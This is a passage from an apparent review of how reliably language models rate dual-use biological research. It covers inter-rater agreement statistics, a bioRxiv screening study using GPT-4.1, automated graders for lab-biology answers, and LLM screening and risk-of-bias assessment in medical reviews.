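Keeping the full range of expert ratings matters most when experts fall into camps. Suppose five experts rate the capability of SudsFold, the invented detergent-enzyme program, as 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Grading models against the median would mark 3 as right and 2 as wrong, even though two experts chose 2 and only one chose 3. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes asking raters to mark every score they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method of making raters pick one score sometimes selected a model that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected by the new method.

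If experts accept a wide range of scores, however, a model can pass by always answering 3. Adding projects that are obviously safe or obviously dangerous, as Greene and colleagues recommend, guards against this. The 15 unanimous verdicts from Godbold and colleagues might be a start, but they are public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

Clear cases can still be hard for a model. When He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on code summaries that had unanimous human ratings for content, the models' agreement with those ratings was only between 0.52 and 0.68. Evaluations should report results on clear and disputed cases separately, because a large number of obvious cases could otherwise hide poor performance on the difficult ones.

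The other remedy is to separate questions of fact from judgements. In *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review*, people assessing clinical trials had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 on whether researchers had properly randomised the order in which they assigned patients to treatments, but only 0.40 on whether they had reported their results selectively. Selective reporting is harder to assess because the reader has to judge what might be missing. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts read microbiology papers and answered questions about them. No two experts gave the same answer on 7.7% of multiple-choice items, compared with 19.8% of items with a graded scale. Some of that gap may come from the number of options.

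Narrow questions may also help raters agree about software. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), raters scored threats on detailed criteria, and a fixed rule turned those scores into a severity band. Pairs of raters ended up with the same band 92% of the time. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), pairs gave the same dual-use score only 52.5% of the time. The tasks were different, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

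Splitting up the rubric does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues suggest following the approach of the US nuclear regulator, which sets a risk limit cautious enough for almost everyone to accept, then requires whatever measures are needed to stay below it. They admit that the risk of deliberate misuse is much harder to model than the risk of a reactor accident. Still, with a shared limit, reviewers would no longer each apply their own.

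A test of a dual-use assessor could therefore check the model's factual answers against the documents and compare its technical estimates with the experts' private scores. Whoever is accountable for the decision would set the cut-off for action, since an average of the experts' personal tolerances has no special authority. For the technical estimates, the method of He and colleagues needs at least four experts per item to give a useful human comparison, or at least six if one group chooses the disputed items and another judges them.

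## Does a language model score research papers consistently?

Researchers can check whether a model's ratings are consistent by running it again on the same papers and comparing the scores. This requires no experts, whereas checking whether the ratings are right requires several for each paper. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested consistency this way on 1,000 biology papers, using a rubric based mainly on the DURC and PEPP categories. No other published study appears to have measured how consistently a language model applies a dual-use rubric to life-science papers.

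### The screening pipeline

The researchers started with 52,713 English-language papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post preprints (papers that journals have not yet reviewed). They used only the titles and abstracts. A keyword search, mostly for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons, kept 2,361 papers (4.5%). The researchers then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, which therefore received about 2% of the original collection.

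GPT-4.1 scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine describe kinds of DURC, such as research that makes a pathogen deadlier or lets it infect new species. Three concern PEPPs: whether the pathogen could spread widely among people, whether the scientists enhanced it, and whether they studied its airborne spread between mammals. The researchers devised the other five, which they call governance criteria. These measure how much usable technical detail the text contains, for example about growing a pathogen or obtaining one outside regulated channels.

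A score of 4 or 5 requires direct evidence, such as a statement that the scientists made a virus spread more easily between ferrets. A 3 requires only partial direct evidence or clear contextual evidence, meaning an experimental design that implies a concern. For instance, using ferrets to study transmission implies that the scientists tested airborne spread, even if the abstract does not mention it.

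The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time in case the order influenced the scores. The researchers averaged the three scores and flagged the 232 papers (23.2%) with an average of at least 3 on any criterion. Of these, 114 reached the cut-off on a DURC criterion, 142 on a PEPP criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. Some papers reached it in more than one group.

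These flags are easy to overinterpret. One PEPP criterion is met by any research involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a paper about a flu vaccine might reach a score of 3 even if nobody had altered a virus. The 2024 US policy applied only if experts also reasonably anticipated a dangerous outcome.

An example in the model's instructions sets an even lower threshold for enhancement. The example paper tested how well H5N1 bird flu viruses from a human, a cow and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. Its title describes a comparison of existing viruses, but the sample answer gives the paper a 3 for enhancement because differences in transmission suggest that the virus could adapt. GPT-4.1 may have followed this example and flagged other comparisons of natural viruses.

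The 23.2% is the share of keyword-selected papers that mention something close to a dual-use category, by a cut-off that Sharma and colleagues chose. It does not estimate how much biology research is DURC, and they do not describe the flagged papers as dangerous or their authors as careless. One flagged paper examined whether a bat coronavirus could infect human cells, which is useful to know before an outbreak. GPT-4.1 gave it average scores above 3 for host range, the tissues the virus infects and pandemic potential. The rubric draws on the 2024 policy, which has since been replaced, so anyone who reuses the rubric will have to revise it.

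### Krippendorff's alpha

The share of papers on which two runs agree is a poor measure of consistency. As with the iGEM experts' votes on safety measures, much of the agreement may come from both sides saying no. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often the runs differ on the same paper. Expected disagreement is how often two scores drawn at random from all the scores, regardless of paper, would differ. As with the agreement scores in the previous section, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A negative value means the runs agree less than they would by chance.

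Suppose two runs each judge the same ten papers, flagging or clearing each one. Both clear eight, both flag one, and they split on the last. The runs agree on 90% of the papers, so the observed disagreement is 0.1. Together they give 20 verdicts, 3 flags and 17 clearances. The chance that two verdicts drawn at random will differ is 2 × (3/20) × (17/19), or 0.268. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.268, or about 0.63.

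This is well below 90% because, of the two papers that at least one run flagged, the runs agreed on only one.

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication researcher the measure is named after, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and treats about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones. The alpha in the example is below both thresholds.

Alpha also depends on how rare the flags are. Suppose two runs assess 1,000 papers, disagree on ten and agree on the other 99%. Alpha is 0.97 if both runs flag 200 of the papers they agree on, but 0.66 if they flag only ten of them. A low alpha on a criterion that few papers meet may come from only a few disagreements.

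For the scale from 0 to 5, Sharma and colleagues used the ordinal version of alpha, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. But it measures the distance between two scores by how many of the ratings lie between them, and most of the ratings in this study were 0. If one criterion had 3,000 ratings, with 2,700 zeros and 60 of each other score, a disagreement between 0 and 1 would count about 130 times as much as one between 2 and 4.

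In data like these, alpha mostly reflects whether the runs agree that a paper deserves any points, whereas flags depend on scores around 3. A model could have a good alpha even if many papers crossed the cut-off between runs, or a poor alpha because of trivial differences between 0 and 1. Scoring the papers three more times and counting how many of the 232 reached the cut-off again would have measured the consistency of the flags directly, but Sharma and colleagues do not report such a test.

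### Which criteria the models scored consistently

For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.797 across the 17 criteria, so none reached 0.80. Sharma and colleagues count eight criteria that reached 0.67, but one of them had an alpha of 0.668, which passes only if the threshold is 0.667.

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They report an alpha above 0.67 on ten criteria, but only five of the values they publish are that high. Two of those were above 0.80, so on its best criteria this model was more consistent than GPT-4.1. Its lowest alpha was 0.25.

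| Criterion | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen could spread widely among people | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Scientists enhanced the pathogen | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Airborne spread between mammals | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Details of genetic or other modifications | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Precise figures, such as an infectious dose | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Methods of growing or producing an agent | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Details relevant to turning an agent into a weapon | 0.40 | 0.50 |
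| Ways to make or acquire an agent | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The table omits the nine DURC criteria because it is unclear which name goes with which result. For example, the paper's reliability table lists the fourth criterion as "Enhanced Transmissibility" and the sixth as "Immune Evasion", but the appendix and the model's instructions list them as "Altered Host Range" and "Altered Tissue Tropism". The model presumably scored the criteria named in its instructions, but a reader cannot be sure that the researchers only mislabelled the results. The names of the PEPP and governance criteria match.

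The order of the criteria also changed between runs, so these alphas reflect both the effect of order and ordinary variation between runs. They would probably have been higher with a fixed order. Because the flags depend on the average of three runs, the final scores are steadier than those from any single run. The previous section's formula for averaging raters gives a rough estimate of the improvement: a reliability of 0.33 for one run becomes about 0.60 for the average of three, and 0.78 becomes about 0.92.

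The model was much more consistent about the pathogen than about how to make or acquire it, most likely because an abstract usually names the pathogen but rarely explains production methods. Those are in the methods section, which the model never saw, so it had to judge what the abstract implied. One example in the instructions gives an anthrax paper 2 out of 5 for production methods because the scientists had regrown the bacteria many times, which "implies scalable production detail". Another careful reader could easily give the same abstract a 0.

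Abstracts caused similar problems in a different field. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) tested models that screened abstracts for laboratory evidence about the effects of genetic variants. The models found 88.5% to 90.4% of the relevant papers, and the remaining errors were consistent with abstracts not making clear whether anyone had tested the variant directly.

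Questions that an abstract can answer are easier. For *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people coded 911 abstracts, with three reading each one. The chance-corrected agreement between the coders and a language model on which AI methods scientists had used was 0.81. Because this measures agreement between people and a model, it is not directly comparable with the alphas, but it suggests that short texts are not a problem in themselves.

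Rarity may be another reason. Only 5.3% of papers reached the cut-off on any governance criterion, compared with 14.2% on a PEPP criterion, so a few disagreements would have lowered the governance alphas more. Sharma and colleagues suggest a third reason, that their governance criteria are loosely defined. They warn that nobody has validated these criteria and that experts should calibrate them before anyone uses the scores to make policy. The three explanations call for different remedies (full texts, more examples of rare cases, and better wording), and the published figures are not enough to distinguish between them.

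The division between concrete facts and technical detail also doesn't fit every row of the table. GPT-4.1 was fairly consistent about the details of modifications, possibly because a modification is often a paper's main result and therefore appears in the abstract. It was inconsistent about airborne spread, a criterion that sounds concrete but requires spread through the air, in mammals, and by a pathogen that is enhanced or has pandemic potential. When a paper met only some of these conditions, the model may have scored it differently from run to run.

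Some of the inconsistency may come from the answer format. The researchers told the model to list only criteria that scored at least 1, and software filled in zeros for the rest. If the model mistakenly omitted a criterion in one run, the data would show a 0, just as if the model had assessed it and scored it 0. Requiring an explicit score for every criterion would remove this ambiguity but make the answers longer.

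### Two control groups and two standards

Sharma and colleagues also tested two groups of papers that should score close to zero, because a model could be consistent and still give points to everything. The groups were 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 500 random papers from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The average score across all 17 criteria was 0.020 for the rejected biology papers and 0.001 for the arXiv papers.

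These results rule out a model that flags papers at random or flags any technical prose, but little else. The researchers compared the model's scores with numbers picked at random from 0 to 5, which average 2.5. A program that gave every paper a 0 would also differ greatly from that benchmark.

The order of the groups is only slightly more informative. The keyword search had already separated papers that name dangerous agents from those that do not, so a program that awarded a point for each dangerous name would rank the groups the same way. A harder test would use harmless papers that mention the same agents, such as a history of anthrax outbreaks. Sharma and colleagues expected the model to clear such papers but did not measure how often it did. They also included no papers that experts had already judged to be DURC, so they could not check whether the model gives those papers high scores.

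GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 1.162, about six times the 0.19 average from GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers do not specify which model scored the control groups. The selected papers scored about ten times as high as the rejected biology papers if it was GPT-OSS-120B, and 58 times as high if it was GPT-4.1.

Two models can be equally consistent and still flag different numbers of papers. Suppose one model scores five papers 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 on each of two runs, and another scores them 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5 on each run. Alpha between runs is 1 for both models, and both put the papers in the same order. But with a cut-off of 3, the first model flags one paper and the second flags three.

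*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* describes a test in which several models rated the relevance of 24 papers to a review of microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all 24 relevant, while GPT-5 Nano rated 13 of them only "somewhat relevant". GPT-5 Nano's explanations showed that it had found the important results in those 13 papers, but it marked papers down if they lacked direct proof of cause. The models understood the papers in much the same way but applied different standards for relevance.

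The same could explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, especially since a score of 3 depends on whether contextual evidence is "clear". However, the size of the gap is doubtful. GPT-4.1's average of 1.162 on 17 criteria comes to about 20 points per paper, the same total as the bird flu study that the instructions use to illustrate high scores (8 for DURC and 12 for PEPP). The average paper can hardly have scored that much when more than three-quarters of the papers did not reach 3 on any criterion and the researchers' own chart shows that most of GPT-4.1's scores were 0. Perhaps the researchers left out the zeros, which would inflate the average, but they do not explain the figure.

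The study also does not report how many papers GPT-OSS-120B would have flagged, or how closely its scores matched those of GPT-4.1 on each paper. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the two models would flag the same papers if each had a suitable cut-off. Anyone who replaces one model with another, or with a newer version, should therefore run both on the same set of papers before reusing the old cut-off. Both models in this study date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a more recent one.

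### What the keyword search may have missed

The keyword search rejected 50,352 papers, and the model had no chance to flag any that the search should have kept. The control group of 500 rejected papers could have helped to estimate how many were missed, but Sharma and colleagues give only the group's average score, not the number of papers that reached the cut-off. Each control paper that reached it would suggest about 100 among all the rejected papers. Even if none did, there could still be up to about 300 (at the 95% confidence level). By comparison, GPT-4.1 would flag about 550 of the 2,361 selected papers if it flagged them at the same rate as the 1,000 it read.

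The search may have missed papers. Godbold and colleagues collected 62 papers in which scientists had moved a harmful gene into a different microbe. Only 12 used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, so a search for that phrase would have missed the other 50.

Searching for the names of agents, as Sharma and colleagues did, avoids that problem but can miss dangerous experiments on agents that aren't on the list. Among papers that did use the phrase, Godbold and colleagues found dangerous experiments involving hepatitis C virus, HIV, rotavirus and *Streptococcus pyogenes*, among others. None of these four is on the keyword list that Sharma and colleagues published. They also searched for terms for laboratory protocols and policy, which the list leaves out, so their search might have caught some of these papers anyway.

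Saving time is no longer a strong reason to use a keyword search first. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) describes a system that screened 10,000 materials science records in four minutes, work that would take a person about 83 hours. At that speed, a model could read all 52,713 bioRxiv abstracts in about 21 minutes. Sharma and colleagues used separate instructions for the DURC, PEPP and governance criteria and ran each set three times. Doing the same for every abstract would take nine passes, or a little over three hours. Scoring 17 criteria would be slower than judging relevance, and the cost would depend on the model, but neither the time nor the cost seems prohibitive.

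Reading every abstract would not make the scores correct, and the study has no evidence that they are, because no experts rated any of the papers. It is possible to check a manageable sample. For *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), a language model sorted abstracts into biology and other subjects. Three researchers then labelled 150 abstracts from each group without knowing the model's decisions. Two people read each abstract, and they initially agreed on 96% of them.

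Sampling abstracts from both the accepted and rejected papers reveals wrongly rejected papers as well as wrongly accepted ones. For a dual-use study, experts would need to read samples of papers that the model flagged, papers that it scored but did not flag, and papers that the keyword search rejected. Experts would also disagree far more about dual-use risk than people do about whether a paper is about biology, so two readers per paper would be too few.

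Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they lack large-scale human validation and that the details that matter most for a dual-use assessment are usually in methods sections, supplements and code repositories. They plan to add full texts and expert ratings. They have released their prompts, rubric and scored dataset, so other groups could do this without waiting for them.

### Other attempts to screen papers, grants and protocols

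Publishers already use AI to look for misuse risks, but they have published little about how well it works. *Harnessing AI to power research integrity* (Reuss, 2025) describes a Springer Nature tool that checks 14 aspects of papers submitted to its journals, including "misuse threats". The company was testing it on more than 100 open-access journals, with a human expert involved at every step. Reuss gives no accuracy figures and does not explain what counts as a misuse threat. Most of the other checks concern routine matters such as data availability and ethics approval, so the tool could perform well overall and still be poor at spotting dual-use research.

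Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, screened CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers, to remove hazardous material from the data that developers use to train language models. A false alarm there removes one document from the training data, whereas a false alarm in a review of research may delay a scientist by weeks. A cut-off that suits one use may therefore be wrong for the other.

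Grant screening has focused more on people than on experiments. According to *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026), the US Transportation Department uses AI to look for links between research grant applicants and foreign adversaries. This may help identify work involving an untrusted institution, but it does not assess how hazardous the research is. To find dangerous gain-of-function research in its existing grants, NIH (2025) told grant holders to review their own projects by the end of June 2025.

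No published test appears to show how consistently a language model scores biosafety protocols, which institutional biosafety committees review before experiments with hazardous biological material begin. The rules for using AI with laboratory protocols are also unsettled. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* summarises a peer-reviewed article that calls for guidelines on using AI to prepare or review applications to these committees and to those that oversee research on people and animals.

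The search by Godbold and colleagues comes closest to a large screening exercise with expert judgements, although no language model scored the papers. They began with 20,099 abstracts containing "gain of function" and used word lists to set aside about 14,750 that concerned human genetics and did not mention microbes. Reviewers sorted the remaining 5,346 by hand, with the help of other software that picked out the organisms and diseases named in the abstracts. They found 145 papers that seemed relevant, but 59 were reviews or policy articles and 47 were experiments on drug resistance. The researchers judged that 15 of the other 39 described dangerous gain-of-function research.

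The 15 papers are fewer than one in a thousand of the original abstracts, though the manual review may have missed some. A model with a specificity of 99% would have wrongly flagged about 200 abstracts in the same collection.

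## How closely do model ratings match expert ratings?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a language model's dual-use ratings of biological tools or papers with an expert panel's. Researchers have compared models with experts on related tasks, such as marking answers about laboratory biology, choosing papers for medical reviews and judging the quality of clinical trials. Models match experts most closely when the rubric spells out what to look for and the document contains it.

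### RAND's automated grader

The most closely related test comes from RAND. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 11 language models could write instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone might use to make harmless stand-ins for biological threats. Because expert graders are slow and expensive, the researchers built an automated grader, a language model that scores each answer against a rubric. The grader gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 the highest marks.

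The researchers report that their grader reached "parity with human experts", but their summary gives no figure for agreement. They call the finding preliminary and want a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also plan to improve the rubrics, for example in how the rubrics handle the order of steps.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, April 2026), a follow-up, reports some error rates. It used 48 of the biology questions, each with an answer written by Mistral-7B, a small open model. Every question has its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. Three biologists with doctorates graded each answer, and the average of their grades was the reference standard.

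GPT-4.1's grades differed from that average by 12% of the scale, which would be about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology used the same rubric, and their grades differed from it by 18.7%. Once the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

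GPT-4.1 was therefore at least roughly as accurate as non-experts with a good rubric. This does not show that it was as accurate as experts. Testing that would require comparing each biologist's ratings with those of the other two. The research assistants' fairly small error also suggests that much of the expertise was already in the rubric.

Accuracy depended heavily on the model and the instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, had an error of 26.3%, worse than the research assistants. When the researchers had it check one criterion at a time, its error fell to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with this method, though the difference may be due to chance. More detailed instructions could also greatly increase error. When GPT-4.1 judged whether a chatbot had complied with a separate set of harmful requests, its error rose from 9.8% to 43.6% after a language model rewrote the rubric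 in more detail.

### Marking an answer and rating a tool

A rubric written for one specific question contains most of the answer. If the question is how to grow a certain bacterium, there might be a point for a suitable temperature, and the grader only has to check whether the answer includes one. But a dual-use rubric uses the same general questions for every tool. One question about SudsFold, the fictional detergent-enzyme program, was what it adds to existing software. Nobody has written down the right answer, and it may not be in the developers' paper, so the grader has to know the competing programs.

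In physics marking, how closely models agree with human markers can depend heavily on the type of task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark school and university work. They compared the models' ranking of the work with the human markers' ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

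The correlation between model and human marks was above 0.6 on structured questions, even when the models had no official solution to consult. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers to these questions, so the result might differ for students' work. The correlation was above 0.83 on scientific plots and close to zero on essays. The essay result may be partly because human markers are also inconsistent when they grade essays. It is also an imprecise estimate, based on only 55 scripts of five essays each.

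Giving the models written marking guidance did not bring their ranking of the essays closer to the human ranking. Giving them marked sample essays brought their average mark close to the human average, but their ranking was still almost unrelated to the human one. A model that rates dual-use risk could fail in the same way. It might rate 13 of the Global Risk Index's 57 tools Red, which is the right number, and still choose the wrong ones. Picking 13 tools at random would identify about three of the Red tools correctly.

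Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models false solutions to some structured questions. The models marked these questions less accurately, which suggests that they relied on the solutions instead of working through the physics. An error in a dual-use rubric could affect every rating in the same way, and the bird flu example in Sharma and colleagues' instructions may have had a similar effect.

The number of options on the scale may also matter. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested three models that graded reports by AI research agents on 2,593 criteria. It measured their agreement with people by macro F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed items and false alarms. When the only options were "met" and "not met", the models scored between 0.72 and 0.76. This is slightly above the 0.709 for HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of answers to health questions, but at least 0.12 below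 the best agreement between people.

Adding a third option for partial credit cut the scores by about 20 points. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous. That may be true, but if the grades were evenly spread, random guesses would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three, so much of the drop would have happened even without more ambiguity.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which is newer and closer to RAND's subject, tests models on 149 tasks that involve extending or modifying published laboratory protocols. GPT-5.6 Terra grades the answers one criterion at a time. Two grader models gave similar scores, which is good evidence of consistency, but both could make the same mistakes.

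*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, distinguishes checking an automated grader against experts from checking it against another automated grader. Evaluators must state which check they did, if either, and get full credit only if they also report the level of agreement. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, notes that an automated grader can match an unreliable human standard by chance, so even close agreement with experts is not conclusive evidence that the grader is reliable.

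### Choosing papers for medical reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study relevant to a medical question. Reviewers read hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts and keep those that meet written criteria, such as trials in adults with type 2 diabetes. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* argues that this work suits language models because the texts are short and the reviewers set the criteria in advance. Screening resembles a first sorting of tools or papers for dual-use risk, and published reviews provide many human decisions to compare with the models' decisions.

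*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested 515 sets of instructions on three older open models from the Llama and Mistral families and compared the models' screening decisions with those of four published reviews. When the models read abstracts, their sensitivity averaged 86.6% and their specificity 30.9%.

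In a separate trial from 2020, 280 people screened 2,000 abstracts with the same sensitivity as the models but a specificity of 79.2%. They kept about a fifth of the irrelevant papers, compared with more than two-thirds for the models. The identical sensitivity is a coincidence, since the two groups read different papers and the models' figure is an average over good and bad instructions.

High sensitivity is also easy to get by accepting nearly everything. The instruction with the highest sensitivity, 98.8%, told the model only that it was a world-class clinical researcher, not what to look for, and the models kept 91% of the irrelevant papers. Instructions that included the review's selection criteria had higher average specificity than those with no information about the review (52.9% vs. 27.6%) but lower average sensitivity (79.9% vs. 84.5%). A more detailed dual-use rubric might likewise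 reduce false alarms but miss more of the dangerous tools.

A stronger model and careful tuning can produce better results. In a 2025 study that Adam and colleagues cite, Cao and colleagues tuned their instructions for a version of GPT-4 and reached a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 85.2% across ten reviews. Pairs of people in the 2020 trial reached about the same sensitivity (97.5%), though again on different papers.

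Other models have had the opposite problem of rejecting too many relevant papers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) compared two open models' decisions with human decisions on 150 papers, 80 of them relevant. Llama 3.3 found 54 of the 80 (67.5%) and Llama 4 Scout found 64 (80%). Both rejected about nine in ten of the irrelevant papers. Neither model found relevant papers reliably enough to be used to exclude papers without human help.

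One likely reason is that a paper had to meet three criteria at once: an AI or data science method, an emergency department setting and a relevant outcome. A single mistaken "no" excluded it. If a model recognises each criterion 93% of the time and its errors are independent, it will find only about 80% of the papers that meet all three. Definitions of dual-use research often combine conditions this way, as the 2024 US policy did.

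Wang and colleagues used both models and had people resolve conflicts and review low-confidence decisions. But no one would have checked a relevant paper that both models confidently rejected. It is hard to judge how many papers were missed this way. The researchers describe the 150 papers as a random sample, and 53% of them were relevant, yet only 21% of all 1,888 records passed the screening. Either the sample had an unusually high share of relevant papers or the screening rejected many relevant ones.

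Of the papers that Llama 4 Scout selected, 89% were relevant. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 5% of items were relevant, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tools, only about 27% of its selections would be correct.

Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming literature screening*, tested 18 models on three reviews. In the largest, people had kept 181 of 4,501 records. The models classified an average of 4,294 records correctly, but rejecting every record would have been correct for 4,320. The models did find some of the relevant papers, but the accuracy figure is almost no guide to how many.

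*Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* reports accuracies near 90% for newer models but advises against using them alone.

### Judging the quality of clinical trials

After choosing the trials, reviewers judge whether flaws in each one could have biased its results. This is closer to dual-use scoring than choosing trials is, because it involves degrees of concern. The standard rubric, RoB 2, covers five areas. In each, reviewers answer narrow "signalling questions", such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

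Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the risk of bias in 40 trials. Three experienced reviewers rated the same trials separately, then agreed on a consensus rating. The researchers also had ratings from the reviews in which the trials originally appeared, which were published by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in reviewing trials. The table shows how often each set of ratings matched the three reviewers' consensus.

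| Source of possible bias | Claude's own rating | Rule applied to Claude's answers | Cochrane's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning patients to treatments | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Departures from the planned treatment (effect of being assigned to it) | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| Departures from the planned treatment (effect of sticking to it) | 55% | 95% | 95% |
| Missing data | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| Measuring the outcome | 76% | 85% | 68% |
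| Selective reporting | 94% | 94% | 78% |

Claude agreed with the reviewers more often than Cochrane did on three of the six rows, but that does not necessarily make it a better judge. Huang and colleagues had refined its instructions on six other trials that the same reviewers had rated, so the instructions probably reflected those reviewers' reading of the rubric. Some Cochrane teams read the rubric differently. For example, one assumed that a trial had used a safeguard it did not report, because the investigator was experienced.

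The table gives some support for having a model answer the narrow questions and leaving the rating to ordinary software. The more convincing result is for measuring the outcome, where the reviewers' ratings were more varied and applying the rule raised the match from 76% to 85%. For the effect of sticking to a treatment, the match rose from 55% to 95%, but the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would also have scored 95%.

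Claude answered about 83% of the signalling questions correctly. In one case, it quoted a passage saying that a psychologist had made the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function, then recorded that the article gave no information about the method. Anyone who checked only that the quotation was genuine would have missed the error. In other cases, Claude miscounted the patients who had completed a trial, which led to wrong answers to later questions about missing data.

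A larger study found much weaker agreement. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek v3, 100 trials that published reviews had rated with RoB 2. Chance-corrected agreement on the overall rating was between 0.06 and 0.13 for these trials, and between 0.27 and 0.39 for another 100 trials rated with the older version of the rubric.

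Trained reviewers do not agree much on RoB 2 ratings either. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual agreement between them at 0.15 to 0.20, so the models had little chance of a high score. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ChatGPT o3 with both published ratings and a new human panel. For one 2012 trial, the published review and the model both gave an overall rating of low risk, while the panel rated it high risk. The model's rating is therefore correct only if the published review is the standard.

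The models in the study by Nyrhi and colleagues also used the rating scale differently from the reviewers. Three of the four flagged at least 94% of the trials that reviewers had rated "some concerns" or "high risk", partly because they gave most trials one of those ratings. They were much worse at identifying the trials with a high risk of bias. ChatGPT o3 found 55% of them and Gemini Flash 2.0 only 5%. If people had reviewed only the trials that a model rated "high risk", they would have missed almost half of the high-risk trials even with ChatGPT o3, the best model. Lowering the cut-off to "some concerns" would have left them reviewing the majority of the trials with most of the models.

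Missing documents also made selective reporting hard for the models to assess. Reviewers detect it by comparing the article with the trial's protocol, the plan that researchers write in advance. The models failed to retrieve public protocols even when they had correctly identified the registration numbers. When Nyrhi and colleagues inserted the published rating wherever a model had marked a trial down for lack of a protocol, agreement on selective reporting reached 0.96. This indicates how much the missing protocols mattered, but because the researchers had supplied the answers, it doesn't measure how well the models would have judged the protocols. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the reviewers considered only the main text of each article, which may help to explain why Claude matched them so often on this criterion.

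These medical studies all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in reading and counting, but they will still need the right documents and a reference standard that people agree on.

### Which criteria carry over to dual-use assessment

Models' accuracy on questions about trials is most likely to carry over to questions about what a document states, such as whether anyone can download a tool's weights or whether its developers tested its output in a laboratory. These resemble signalling questions about how a trial assigned its patients. A newer model may answer more than 83% of such questions correctly, but anyone using one should measure its error rate on a sample.

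But clinical trials are an unusually favourable case. Medical journals expect authors to report how they assigned patients to treatments, so leaving this out is a warning sign. Developers of biological tools have no comparable duty to discuss misuse. For criteria that depend on supplements, code repositories or training data, someone has to give the model those files or confirm that it has found them.

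Models may match experts on some technical judgements if experts can break them into observable parts. To rate SudsFold's capability, for example, a model could check whether the program's training data covered many protein families, whether its developers reported results on more than one family, and whether it accepts any sequence. Software could then combine the answers by a published rule. Experts would need to choose the parts themselves. When Dev and colleagues had a language model split up the rubric for judging responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%.

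Overall risk ratings are much less likely to carry over. The nearest equivalents are the physics essays and the overall RoB 2 rating. On both, the models' agreement with people was only slightly better than chance.

This research has no real equivalent of two of the most important dual-use questions: what a tool adds to what an attacker can already do, and how bad the result could be. A trial reviewer judges an experiment that has already happened, while a dual-use assessor has to imagine how someone might misuse a tool, often from a paper that never mentions misuse. Good results on medical papers are therefore weak evidence that a model can answer either question. Testing this would require experts to rate real tools on both questions without seeing the model's scores.

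## Do models recognise hazards that the wording does not reveal?

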